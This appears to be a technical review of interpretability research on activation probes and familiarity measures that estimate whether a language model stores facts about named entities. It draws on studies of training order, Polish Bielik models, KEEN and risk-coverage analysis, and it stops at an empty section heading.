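Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger's training-order experiment in *Fresh in memory* (2025) offers the strongest case that a gate can be right about individual held-out entities. They took 16,000 famous people, replaced their names with random aliases such as "sjdhf", and wrote four questions and answers about each person, on topics such as birth date, occupation and nationality. They split the aliases into six batches and trained Llama-3.2-1B on one batch after another, so they knew when each alias had appeared in training.

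They then asked the model about the aliases in wordings not used in training, such as "Who is sjdhf?", and recorded its activations. For each pair of batches, they trained a logistic-regression probe on 80% of the aliases and tested it on the other 20%. The probe distinguished the first batch from the last with more than 90% accuracy. Accuracy was lower for adjacent batches. It was also lower, at about 80%, for more natural aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse". The average activations of the six batches also lay along a line in the order of training.

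The controls are good. Probe accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the model trained on all the batches mixed together from the start, when it had no training on the aliases, and when the researchers shuffled the labels. The probes therefore weren't identifying batches from the spelling of the aliases. Matching the batches on measures of the model's confidence, or on simple properties of the activations such as their size, removed only a little of the signal. The design comes close to the random assignment that Braun's standard requires, and the test aliases weren't used to fit the probe.

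A gate built on this probe would thus detect only which of two training batches an alias belongs to, and it would be right for roughly nine in ten aliases it was not trained on.

The signal only approximately reflects when the model learned a fact. Training again on an old batch moved that batch to the recent end of the line. Training on one batch for 15 passes instead of five pushed it further in the same direction, so the signal also reflects the amount of training. After 30 further passes through all six batches mixed together, every alias had appeared equally recently in training, yet a probe could still distinguish the first batch from the last with 63% accuracy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave a more exact interpretation open.

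### What carries over to a new entity

A linear probe's coefficients come entirely from the entities it trained on, so they contain no information about a new one. Any information specific to the alias "sjdhf" must come from the activations it produces, which the probe reduces to a single score. The probe's accuracy on held-out aliases shows that this score measures a property they share with the training aliases. The score can't show which facts the model stores about "sjdhf", because the same score is compatible with a stored birth date, a stored occupation, or both.

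The same limit appears in intervention experiments. Shih and colleagues took values along the authority direction from colour questions and inserted them into questions about what objects are made of, along directions learned for the material questions. This reproduced 68% of the effect of authoritative wording, and inserting the average value over many colour prompts reproduced 70%. The value evidently reflected high or low authority regardless of which object, such as grass or the sky, the donor prompt mentioned.

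A signal shared by a whole class of facts could support the claim that a model stores something about a specific entity, even without identifying the fact, provided that the signal is absent for entities in the same domain for which the model stores no such fact. The retrieval state in Pythia fails this test on the currency prompts because it appears there without a stored currency. Whether the training-order signal passes depends on which entities are among the candidates.

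### When the model trained on every candidate

One objection is that a batch label does imply storage. The finished model trained on every alias in all six batches. If the probe correctly places "sjdhf" in the last batch, the model trained on facts about "sjdhf" and presumably stores at least one of them.

The inference is sound, but the probe contributes nothing to it, because all the evidence for storage comes from the training records. If the model stores facts about every candidate, there are no unstored candidates for the gate to reject, and the probability that the model stores facts about "sjdhf" is 1 before the probe runs. That probability stays 1 whichever batch the probe selects, even the wrong one.

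Including aliases the model had never seen among the candidates would test the gate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues examined such aliases by saving the model partway through the sequence. From the fourth stage onwards, the first batch's average position along the recency direction was indistinguishable from that of batches the model had not yet seen. A first-versus-last probe has no label for a never-seen alias and would probably assign it to the first batch. An auditor who took "first batch" to mean "stored" would then wrongly conclude that the model had stored facts about that alias.

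A different direction, from never-seen to seen, did separate the averages. It also put the batches in the order they were trained on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the probes for known and unknown entities in Ferrando and colleagues' work may use the same signal. A gate that used this direction would be closer to what the auditor needs, but averages don't show how many individual aliases it would misclassify. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also cite earlier work in which old knowledge persisted in a model's representations after its accuracy on the task had declined, so a trace of training could remain after the model can no longer answer.

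The objection is stronger when batches differ in how much the model retains. Suppose a developer trained a model on two equally large batches of footballers, and tests show that it can recall facts about 95% of the later batch but only 40% of the earlier one. Without a gate, the chance that it can recall facts about a randomly chosen player is 67.5%. Now add a gate that identifies the batch correctly 90% of the time. When it indicates the later batch, the chance rises to

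$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.895$$

and when it indicates the earlier one, the chance falls to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.455. This is useful evidence about a held-out player, and the gate did contribute to it.

However, this probability comes from the player's batch. The calculation assumes that, within a batch, the gate's reading is unrelated to whether the model can recall the player. If so, an auditor can't use the gate to tell the forgotten 5% of the later batch from the other 95%. The assumption could be wrong. More training moves a batch along the same direction, so well-rehearsed players might score higher than others in their batch. To find out, the developer would have to compare remembered and forgotten players from the same batch.

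In one experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested individual questions rather than whole entities. They included every alias in both of two training stages but asked different questions about it in each, such as its birth date in the first and its occupation in the second. Probes correctly identified the stage that had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time. After further training on the mixed data, they could no longer distinguish the stages at all, although the batch signal for whole entities had survived the same training.

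## Familiarity with a name

The aliases in Krasheninnikov's experiment differed in when they appeared during training. Most gates for famous and obscure names respond instead to familiarity, a signal in the model's activations that a name resembles those that appeared often in training. Familiarity tends to accompany three other properties: existence (whether the entity is real), exposure (how much the training text mentions it), and knowledge (what the model can recall about it).

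All four usually hold for Robert Lewandowski, so his name is a poor test of which one a gate detects. Sherlock Holmes is fictional, but his name is common in training data and models can describe his cases. The training data contains nothing about a real footballer who made his debut after it ends.

Researchers can look up existence in a reference work, count exposure in a training corpus, and test knowledge with questions, as Ferrando and colleagues did. Familiarity is harder to pin down. Usually someone trains a probe to tell famous names from other names and calls whatever it detects familiarity, so the meaning depends on which other names they chose. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) takes a more direct route and averages the log-probability that the model gives to each token of a name:

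$$\mathrm{Fam}(e) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log P(t_\ell \mid t_{<\ell})$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the name and $t_\ell$ is its $\ell$-th token. Across 22 models, the rank correlation between this score and Wikipedia page views averaged 0.70 (1.0 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation). But the score measures how predictable a string is, and "Jan Kowalski", the Polish counterpart of "John Smith", is predictable no matter which person it refers to.

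### Measuring how concentrated the activity is

Brzezinka's study of the four Bielik models, a single-author preprint from July 2026, is the most detailed test of such a signal on Polish names. Athletes were one of its four domains. Cities, writers and musicians each had their own 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names, which makes 504 prompts per model. (The number 42 is a nod to Douglas Adams, not the outcome of a power calculation.)

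Besides the probe, Brzezinka tried two measures that involve no training. He started from an analogy with physics. Recalling a fact might excite a few neurons strongly, while making one up might spread weaker activity over many. To test this, he took the activations $a_i$ of the MLP neurons in one layer, at the last token of the question, and converted them into shares of the total:

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

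The inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the entropy $S$ then summarize how evenly the neurons divide the activity:

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Suppose a layer has three neurons with activations 3, −1 and 0. Their squares are 9, 1 and 0, so the shares are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The IPR is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and the entropy is about 0.33. If the activations are 2, 2 and 2 instead, each share is one third, the IPR falls to 0.33 and the entropy rises to 1.10. The reciprocal of the IPR is roughly the number of active neurons, 1.2 in the first case and 3 in the second. Multiplying the activations by ten changes neither measure, since only the shares matter. Two names could also activate entirely different neurons and get the same score, because neither measure depends on which neurons are active.

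A few neurons in large models have enormous activations on almost any input and would dominate both sums, so Brzezinka clipped each layer's activations at their 99th percentile. He also tried three other settings on the smallest model. With these, the best layer's entropy still separated famous from invented athletes, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.91, compared with 0.944 at the 99th percentile. Individual layers were much less stable. At layer 22, which had scored 0.944, clipping at the 95th percentile reduced the AUROC to 0.509, about chance.

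He calls the two measures unsupervised, and their formulas work without labels. But he used the labels to choose the layer and the better of the two measures, and he counted a separation in either direction, so no score could fall below 0.5. When he made the choice on half of the athletes and tested it on the other half, the average scores were still 0.93 to 0.97.

### Famous, obscure and invented names

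Across all four domains and all four models, the better dispersion measure separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, and the probe was as close to perfect in the other domains as it was for athletes. The obscure names show what kind of difference these scores reflect. For athletes, the results were:

| Model | Famous vs invented, probe | Famous vs invented, dispersion | Famous vs obscure, dispersion | Obscure vs invented, dispersion |
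|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 |

Dispersion separated famous athletes from obscure ones as well as it separated famous athletes from invented ones, and the scores for famous against obscure were 0.96 or higher in every domain. It was much worse at telling obscure athletes from invented ones. A gate that detected existence would instead group the famous and obscure athletes together, since both are real, and set the invented ones apart. Brzezinka concludes that the gate "reads familiarity, not existence", and the data support this conclusion.

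Still, the scores in the last column are above 0.5, and the probe did better on that comparison than dispersion, at 0.82 to 0.91. Brzezinka suggests that the invented names may look slightly wrong in a way that affects the activations, or that the models may have a little real familiarity with the obscure athletes. Chance may also explain part of the dispersion result. In his permutation tests on famous and invented athletes, which also had 84 names each, the best layer and measure reached about 0.70 to 0.72 on one random labelling in twenty. The 1.5B model's 0.699 is no better than that, and the 4.5B model's 0.741 is not much better.

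To test whether the signal depends on the model or only on the list of names, Brzezinka ran the same prompts through two Gemma-4 models, which don't specialize in Polish. Dispersion still separated famous from invented cities and writers, with scores of 0.92 to 1.00. Scores were only 0.66 to 0.87 for athletes and musicians, most of whom are famous mainly in Poland. The same athletes were evidently less familiar to Gemma than to Bielik. This pattern would be expected if the signal reflects the model's own familiarity with a name, and would be hard to explain if the measures were only detecting odd spellings in the invented names.

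The larger Gemma model also refused to answer in all five attempts for 7 famous, 28 obscure and 24 invented athletes. Like the dispersion scores, its refusals did not separate real athletes from invented ones. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals.

### Token counts and question wording

Rare names tend to break into more tokens than common ones, so a gate could separate famous from invented names by their length. Brzezinka matched the lengths only roughly. The two smaller Bielik models share a tokenizer, which split famous athletes' names into 3.2 tokens on average and invented ones into 3.9. Token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.68 for these models and 0.61 for the two larger ones, which use another tokenizer. For writers and musicians, token count gave an AUROC close to 0.5 while dispersion gave 0.95 to 0.98, so length can't account for much of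 the signal.

Using only real names does not remove the problem. Token count separated famous from obscure athletes at 0.69 under the smaller models' tokenizer, slightly better than it separated famous from invented ones. Under the other tokenizer, token count's score fell to 0.52, while dispersion's remained at 0.97 or above. Matching names by token count also has limits, because tokenizers generally give common strings fewer tokens, so a low count can itself reflect fame. The names of some large Polish cities are a single token, and no invented name can match that.

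Brzezinka's second study matched real and invented names more closely, so that token count separated them at about chance (AUROC 0.49 to 0.52) under the tokenizers of four model families. Probes still distinguished real names from invented ones in every family, and in the Polish-adapted models the probe scores also rose with a name's popularity.

The switch from "who is" for people to "what is" for cities was a bigger problem, because both the kind of entity and the question changed when a probe trained on cities was tested on musicians. Transfer among athletes, writers and musicians was nearly perfect, at 0.985 to 0.998. Transfer to or from cities was 0.08 to 0.13 lower on average in the three larger models, but not in the smallest.

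With Brzezinka's neutral question, the losses disappeared for probes trained on writers and tested on cities. The worst scores came from probes trained on cities and tested on athletes (in the 7B model) or musicians (in the 11B model), but he repeated only cities and writers with the neutral question. Probes trained on cities still did worse on writers in larger models. He suggests that the activations for cities lie closer together, so a boundary that fits them generalizes poorly. He did not test this, and the neutral question leaves a good part of the failure unexplained.

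A working gate is more sensitive to wording than these AUROC scores indicate. If a new question raised every name's score by the same amount, the order of the names, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same, but a gate with a fixed threshold might open for the invented names too. A developer who changes the prompt would need to check the threshold again even if the probe transfers perfectly.

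### Familiar athletes and wrong answers

Brzezinka had each model describe every athlete five times, in at most 64 tokens per answer. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the answers about the famous athletes. The strict rule counted an athlete only if all five answers were factually correct. A softer rule required the right identity and sport and no invented major achievements, but allowed omissions and sentences the token limit had cut off.

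| Model | Familiarity signal (dispersion AUROC) | Strict, 5 of 5 correct | Soft, 5 of 5 correct | Soft, at least 3 of 5 correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 19 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 36 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 34 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 41 of 42 |

Reliability rose steeply with model size, but the familiarity signal was already near its maximum in the smallest model. In the 1.5B model, a gate tuned to separate famous athletes from invented ones would open for nearly all 42 famous athletes, yet the model would describe none of them correctly in all five attempts.

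Familiarity may also grow with model size, but this contrast is too easy to reveal it, since Lewandowski is more familiar than Lewandowicz to every model. Even if familiarity does grow, the gate is still not good evidence of stored knowledge, because the 1.5B model's score was already high when its answers were mostly unreliable.

A model that fails in the strict column may still store something about the athlete. The small models mostly failed by giving the right identity and adding false honours, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. A model that correctly calls him a footballer and then invents a title may well store one fact about him, which is all an entity-level claim requires. On the softest rule, the 1.5B model passes for 19 of the 42 athletes. Some of those passes could be lucky guesses, because the list of likely sports is short, and the model may store facts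 about some of the other 23 that this question did not bring out. The experiment clearly shows that a model can be familiar with a name and still be unreliable about it, but it is weaker evidence that the models were familiar with athletes about whom they stored nothing.

A more direct test leaves out the obscure and invented names and measures whether the activations separate the famous athletes a model describes correctly from those it gets wrong. The results were poor and erratic. In the 11B model, the probe scored 0.929 under the soft five-out-of-five rule, but only nine athletes were in the wrong-answer group. In the 1.5B model, it scored 0.584 under the three-out-of-five rule, which gave the most even groups (23 wrong and 19 right). That was lower than the 0.677 scored with randomly shuffled labels. Brzezinka treats the best result as suggestive and the rest as largely negative, which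 seems right with 42 names.

He also reports that semantic entropy, the method that compares several sampled answers, does better than dispersion at detecting wrong answers, with a score of 0.87 in the 11B model. The two comparisons use different athletes. The dispersion figures cover only famous ones, while the 0.87 covers all three groups, including 84 obscure and invented athletes whose descriptions were presumably almost all wrong. Familiarity alone would do well on that larger set. Suppose dispersion ranks the 19 athletes that the 11B model described correctly above the obscure and invented ones with an AUROC of 0.97, as it does for famous athletes in general, and is at chance against the 23 other famous athletes. Its score over the whole set would be

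$$\frac{84}{107} \times 0.97 + \frac{23}{107} \times 0.5 \approx 0.87$$

which is the same as the score for semantic entropy. The advantage may be real, but a fair test would have to run both methods on the famous athletes alone.

The numbers of correct answers also depend on the judge. Claude models did all the automatic judging, so a shared gap in their knowledge of Polish sport would affect every column. The strict judge counted answers as wrong if the token limit had cut them off or if its own verdict was unreadable. Brzezinka read 615 of the soft verdicts himself and found two that looked anomalous. With 42 athletes, the 11B model's 19 strict successes are compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 60%. None of this could plausibly eliminate the rise from 0 to 19, but the exact numbers are of little use outside this study.

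### Checking exposure in the training text

Brzezinka assumed that his famous names appeared often in the models' training data and his obscure ones rarely, because nobody outside the developers can search Bielik's full training data. *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, from August 2026, used the Pythia models, which were trained only on the Pile, a public corpus. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, whose account of conversation implies that a speaker who is unsure of the details should say something vaguer. For example, a speaker who is unsure which state the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in might just say "Australia".

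The study took facts from Wikipedia for eight relations, such as a person's birthplace or a company's headquarters. For each name, the language model Gemma 4 generated invented replacements of a similar background. For example, an Australian-sounding name replaced Peiper's. In models with more than two billion parameters, a logistic-regression probe on the activations at the last token of the name distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.90. Results were weaker in smaller models, which went down to 70 million parameters.

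The researchers describe this as predicting whether the entity occurred in the training data, but the probe's labels were "real" and "invented". They checked occurrence only for samples of 1,000 names per relation, half real and half invented. In those samples, the median real name occurred 112 to 1,989 times in the Pile's training text, depending on the relation, and the median invented name occurred zero to two times. Checking samples is much better than assuming that famous names appeared in the training data, but individual names may still be mislabeled.

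A median of two means that, in at least one relation, about half of the sampled invented names occurred in the training text. A probe that responded to any occurrence would score those names as high as the real ones, so its AUROC for separating real from invented names in that relation would be at most about 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The larger models scored above 0.90, so unless that relation is an exception, their probes were responding to names that occur often, not to every name that occurs. Results were weakest for the relation between people and places, which also had the most invented names in the corpus. The researchers reasonably suggest that mislabelled names made the probe's task harder.

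Reading at the last token of the name also allows the lexical confound that led Brzezinka to read at the end of the question. The real names came from Wikipedia and a language model made up the others, so the two sets could differ in ways that have little to do with exposure. The researchers asked for invented names that resembled the real ones, but they report no text-only classifier to show how well spelling alone separates the two sets.

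This study counts occurrences with infini-gram, a search index that finds exact sequences of tokens. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes that such a count misses copies with different punctuation or line breaks, and that a failed query can look like a count of zero. In Polish, the count would also miss inflected forms, such as "Lewandowskiego", unless someone searched for them separately.

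Page views are no substitute for counts of training exposure when the person is obscure, like the goalkeeper, which is where the measure matters most. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted names and aliases in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo 3 models. From a random sample of people, the study kept the 200 with the most occurrences and the 200 with the fewest. The rank correlation between page views and exposure was 0.82 over all 400 people, but 0.003 among the 200 rarest. Page views therefore separated famous people from obscure ones, but gave no indication of which obscure people appeared more often in the training data.

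### A name that many people share

Suppose the goalkeeper is called Jan Kowalski. A count of his name in a training corpus would include every other Jan Kowalski, so the count could be high even if the corpus never mentions the goalkeeper. Mozafari and colleagues dealt with a version of this problem by having GPT-4.1 remove aliases that could refer to something else, such as "us" for the United States. This works for nicknames but not for a person whose only name is ambiguous.

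A gate could also open just because both words of the goalkeeper's name appear many times in the training data, often side by side, even if the model stores nothing about this person. Adding "the goalkeeper" to the question might help, because activations read at the end of the prompt can reflect both the name and the description. But the training data may include many goalkeepers and many people named Kowalski without including this particular goalkeeper.

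Tests of knowledge need an extra condition when people share a name. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) credits a model with recognizing someone only if it gives a specific fact that a reader could not guess from the question and that is true of that person, not of a namesake. If a model asked about Kowalski the goalkeeper gave the birth year of Kowalski the politician, the answer would count against recognition. A familiarity gate has no comparable safeguard, because its score does not indicate which Kowalski, if any, the model recognizes.

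### A plausible invented name

"Roman Lewandowicz" combines a common first name with a plausible surname. If familiarity is resemblance to names that appeared often in the model's training data, this one should be somewhat familiar, and the results for obscure and invented names are consistent with this. In that case, a gate that opened for the name would have measured resemblance correctly, and the mistake would be to treat resemblance as a sign of stored facts.

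The size of the effect depends on how closely the invented name resembles a real one. In *When the Text Is Silent*, model outputs identified slightly altered names as the famous originals far more often than they described fully synthetic names as known. Some of these matches are sensible, since a person who types "Lewandowsky" probably means the footballer Lewandowski. A gate that opened for such a misspelling would be useful, but it would be misleading if the altered name belonged to a different, real person.

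The contents of the activations may separate the cases better than a single familiarity score. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) paired real people with invented names of the same token count, such as "Halvard Kessler", in the small model Phi-2. It converted the activations at one late layer into scores for vocabulary words and compared the scores for the two prompts. For real people, the difference pointed to associated facts: alternating current for Tesla, radioactivity for Curie, and gravity for Newton. For the invented names, it pointed only to fragments of the names themselves. These few, very famous examples don't show that the method would find facts about an obscure goalkeeper, but they are evidence about the content of a specific entity's representation, which dispersion can't provide.

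### A name seen often without facts

The last case is an amateur runner whose name occurs in thousands of race results. The name would probably be familiar to the model, but the results contain very little about her, usually just a country and a time. A model might learn that she is a Polish runner without learning where she was born or who coached her.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, provide indirect evidence that mentions alone are not enough. They studied 25 relations, such as a country and its largest city, and asked whether a single linear formula could turn the model's activations for the subject into those for the answer. They tested each formula by editing the subject's activations and checking whether the model's answer changed to the intended one. In two OLMo models, success correlated at 0.82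 with how often the subject and answer occurred together in the training text, but at only 0.66 with how often the subject occurred. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) likewise found that the frequency of a fact strongly predicts whether OLMo recalls it.

If the same holds for individual people, a thousand race results would teach the model less about a runner's birthplace than a much smaller number of sentences that mention both the runner and the birthplace. This is an extrapolation, because Merullo and colleagues compared averages for whole relations, and frequent subjects also tend to have frequent answers. An experiment could settle it by adding invented runners to a training corpus, all mentioned equally often, half only in results tables and half in short biographies. If a gate opened equally for both groups but the model could answer questions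 only about the second, the gate would be responding to familiarity, not stored facts.

A model can also learn facts without a matching change in its signal of knowing them. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on new facts, then had them judge, yes or no, whether they could answer each question. This judgement is about a question rather than a name, so it is not familiarity, but developers could use it for the same decisions. Accuracy rose in all seven models, while the AUROC of the judgement fell in six. In the worst case, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, but its AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. A developer who teaches a model about the runner would need to retest the old gate before relying on it, because it may stay closed on facts the model now has.

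## Familiarity compared with usable knowledge

A gate that responds only to familiarity could still be good evidence of how much usable knowledge a model has about an entity, if models reliably have more of it for more familiar names. To test this, researchers have to compare the gate's score for each entity with the model's answers about it.

### Predicting accuracy from a name

The first direct attempt was KEEN, short for Knowledge Estimation of ENtities, which Gottesman and Geva introduced in 2024. KEEN doesn't sort entities into known and unknown. It predicts what share of common questions about an entity the model will answer correctly. For an entity $s$ with $n$ questions, the target is

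$$y^{(s)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

where $a_i$ is the right answer to question $i$, $\hat a_i$ is the model's answer, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A model that answers three of five questions about Napoleon correctly gives him a target of 0.6.

The main experiment used 3,472 entities, with about five questions each. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right name, or one of its aliases, for at least one phrasing of the question. The probe itself never sees a question:

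1. Give the model the words "This document describes Napoleon".
2. Read the residual stream at the last token of the name, in three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the model.
3. Rescale every number to lie between 0 and 1, and average the three vectors.
4. Multiply the result by learned coefficients, add up the products and convert the sum to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. This is the predicted accuracy.

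Training fitted the coefficients to 65% of the entities by minimizing squared error. On held-out test entities, the predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models from the GPT-2, Pythia, LLaMA2 and Vicuna families. The predictions therefore account for between a third and just under half of the variation in accuracy (the square of the correlation).

Wikipedia page views did much worse, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.32. That comparison is a little unfair, because the correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and a few famous pages receive an enormous share of views. When Gottesman and Geva put page views on a logarithmic scale with a cut-off, KEEN still had the higher correlation on every task. The margin was only 0.66 to 0.65 for predicting the share of true claims in a biography written by Vicuna 13B. Probes trained on the short questions also predicted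 this share, with correlations of about 0.6, so they had learned more than the quirks of one question format.

Some of KEEN's success may come from recognizing what type of entity a name refers to. Gottesman and Geva translated the activations into scores for vocabulary words and found that "Senator" and "Players" raised the predicted accuracy in Pythia 12B, as "Movie" did in Vicuna 13B. Sampled entities with high scores for such words had accuracies 0.20 to 0.55 above the average. A probe that had learned only that a model answers questions about films more accurately than questions about other things would therefore get a positive correlation on a mixed test set. The reported correlations pool all types of entity, so they don't show how well KEEN ranks one film against another.

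KEEN's predictions also cluster too closely around the middle. For entities on which the model got half or fewer of the questions right, KEEN usually predicted between 0.1 and 0.5, and it tended to overestimate the model's knowledge of the least-known ones. It may therefore give an obscure goalkeeper a score of 0.2 even if the model gets every question about him wrong. The score also doesn't show which facts are missing. As Gottesman and Geva point out, a prediction of 55% for Napoleon does not reveal whether the model knows which military academy he attended.

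### When answers and scores come apart

To see whether the KEEN score follows changes in knowledge, Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about an entity, separately for each of 20 entities. They kept the original probe. On average, accuracy on the chosen entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18.

Gottesman and Geva write in their introduction that the scores of other entities tended to fall, but in their detailed results these scores stayed roughly constant while the model's accuracy fell. They picked out 85 entities where this mismatch was large. The model's accuracy on them dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, while their average score rose only from 0.46 to 0.49.

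The probe may have been insensitive to forgetting, or the model may have still stored the facts but stopped producing them. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers took the activations for the entity's name from an intermediate layer of the retrained model and inserted them into its second-to-last layer, so that most of the later layers could not alter them. Accuracy rose by 0.24, to within 0.01 of its original level. The facts were evidently still available in the middle of the model, and the later layers were suppressing them.

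For these 85 entities, KEEN was a good guide to what the model stored but a poor one to what it would answer. An auditor would have been right to take the score as a sign that the facts survived, but a router that relied on it would have let the model answer too often. Gottesman and Geva selected entities whose scores had not moved, so the experiment doesn't show how common such cases are.

### Ten levels of popularity

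Brzezinka's second study replaced the contrast between famous and invented names with a graded scale. In each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), he chose 300 real entities, with 30 from each tenth of the range of Polish Wikipedia page views, and added 60 invented names. He tested twelve models on the resulting 1,440 names. The models came from four families: Bielik, Gemma-4, PLLuM (further trained on Polish text) and Qwen3 (multilingual, with no Polish focus).

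Among real entities, the rank correlation between the probe's score and page views was 0.35 to 0.57 in the Bielik models and 0.28 to 0.36 in PLLuM, but never above 0.11 in the other two families. Further training on Polish text apparently raised it, since the correlation was 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo and 0.28 in the PLLuM model built from it. Size alone doesn't account for the higher correlations, because Qwen3 rose only from 0.08 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.11 at 14 billion. Taking the probe's positive training examples from the most popular 30% of entities also raised the correlation somewhat, but this had almost no effect in Qwen3, so it can't explain the difference between families.

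To compare the scores with the models' answers, Brzezinka tested the largest model in each family on 320 names, 240 real and 80 invented, that he had kept out of the probe's training data. Each model wrote five one-sentence descriptions of each entity, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers about real entities by a strict standard. The table gives AUROCs for the probe and for semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers disagree.

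| Model | Real vs invented, probe | Real vs invented, semantic entropy | Mostly wrong vs mostly right, probe | Mostly wrong vs mostly right, semantic entropy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.805 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0.585 | 0.722 | 0.782 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0.480 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 0.477 | 0.409 | 0.761 |

The probe was clearly better at detecting invented names. But a classifier that saw only short sequences of letters in the name, and no activations, scored 0.786, where chance is 0.5. Its improvement over chance was between two thirds and four fifths of the probe's.

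Qwen3's score of 0.859 implies little about its knowledge, because its answers were mostly right for only 7 of the 240 real entities. A gate that opened for 80% of the real entities would open for 192 of them, and the model would be reliable about at most seven. Qwen3 may have partial knowledge of the others, since the strict standard counts a sentence with the right profession and a false prize as wrong. Even so, a user of this gate would mostly get false statements about real people.

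### Predicting wrong answers

The right-hand half of the table is closer to what a router needs, but the four probe scores are not equally trustworthy. Bielik's 0.764 is based on 51 entities with mostly right answers, a count derived from its error rate, while Qwen3's 0.914 is based on only seven. Each of the seven accounts for a seventh of the AUROC, so the score would have dropped by 0.14 if one had ranked last instead of first. Brzezinka gives a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.99 for Qwen3's score. The difference between the best and second-best methods was not statistically reliable in any of the four models.

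Faulty labels explain why Gemma's 0.409 seems to show that the model did better on less familiar entities. Gemma was the only model that declined questions, in 533 of its 1,200 answers about real entities, and the judge often marked a refusal as correct. (The preprint's main text puts the share at about 88%, but a footnote gives 327 of 543, or about 60%.) Gemma declined mostly when the name was unfamiliar, so unfamiliar entities received "correct" labels for answers that contained no facts. Without the refusals, Gemma was mostly right about only 13 of the 149 entities it answered about, which Brzezinka considers too few for an estimate.

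Gemma's refusals were also an imperfect measure of knowledge. It declined to answer 52 to 64% of the time when asked about people, depending on their profession, but only 3% when asked about cities. A probe trained to predict these refusals could score well just by distinguishing people from cities.

A probe that tracked only prominence would also predict errors, since Bielik's accuracy rises steeply with page views. Brzezinka reports that the probe's score improved the prediction of errors even after controlling for page views and domain (p = 0.013 for Bielik and p < 0.001 for Qwen3). This is the study's best evidence that the score reflects knowledge as well as prominence. It is still weak, because the Qwen3 result depends on the same seven entities and Brzezinka calls the question open elsewhere in the preprint. He also claims that a gate based on the probe beat one based on page views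 alone in Bielik, but the printed scores favour page views (0.606, against 0.662 for the probe, on a measure where lower is better).

The study tested whether probes transfer between Polish and English questions. Bielik's probes passed this test on new entities, while Gemma's passed only in part. Because the labels were "famous" and "invented", the test measured only familiarity, not whether the ability to predict wrong answers also transfers. Within a single language, Gemma's scores were no better with English questions than with Polish ones, which suggests that its difficulty was with the Polish names, not Polish grammar.

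### How many wrong answers a gate prevents

A risk–coverage curve shows how much a gate improves the answers users see, which an AUROC doesn't show directly. The model answers only for entities where the gate's confidence is above a cut-off. Coverage is the share of entities it answers for, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average risk over every possible cut-off, so lower is better.

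If a model is right about two of four entities and the gate ranks them in the order right, wrong, right, wrong, the risk after each successive answer is 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The average of these risks, the AURC, is 0.33. A perfect gate would rank both right answers first, for risks of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2 and an AURC of 0.21. The AURC can't reach zero here because at full coverage the model also answers the two questions it gets wrong. When a model is wrong about nearly everything, even a perfect gate has a high AURC.

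This matters for Brzezinka's results, where the raw figures look dismal. His error rates imply that Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 were right about 51, 25 and 7 of the 320 names, with all 80 invented names counted as errors. Those counts fix the score a perfect gate would get, shown in the last column:

| Model | No gate | Probe | Semantic entropy | Perfect gate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bielik-11B | 0.841 | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.549 |
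| PLLuM-12B | 0.922 | 0.852 | 0.811 | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.978 | 0.923 | 0.944 | 0.896 |

In Bielik, both methods get about halfway from no gate to a perfect one. Semantic entropy does better in PLLuM, and the probe does better in Qwen3. Brzezinka's average over all four models favours semantic entropy (0.708 versus 0.797), but most of that gap comes from Gemma and its mislabelled refusals. The averages over the three models in the table are almost the same (0.817 and 0.825). The probe is arguably the better choice for routing because it needs no sampled answers.

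However, the mix of names in the test set helps the probe. A quarter of the names are invented, each of these counts as an error, and the probe learned specifically to detect invented names. It would lose that advantage on a site whose readers ask only about real players.

### Answers a model holds but does not produce

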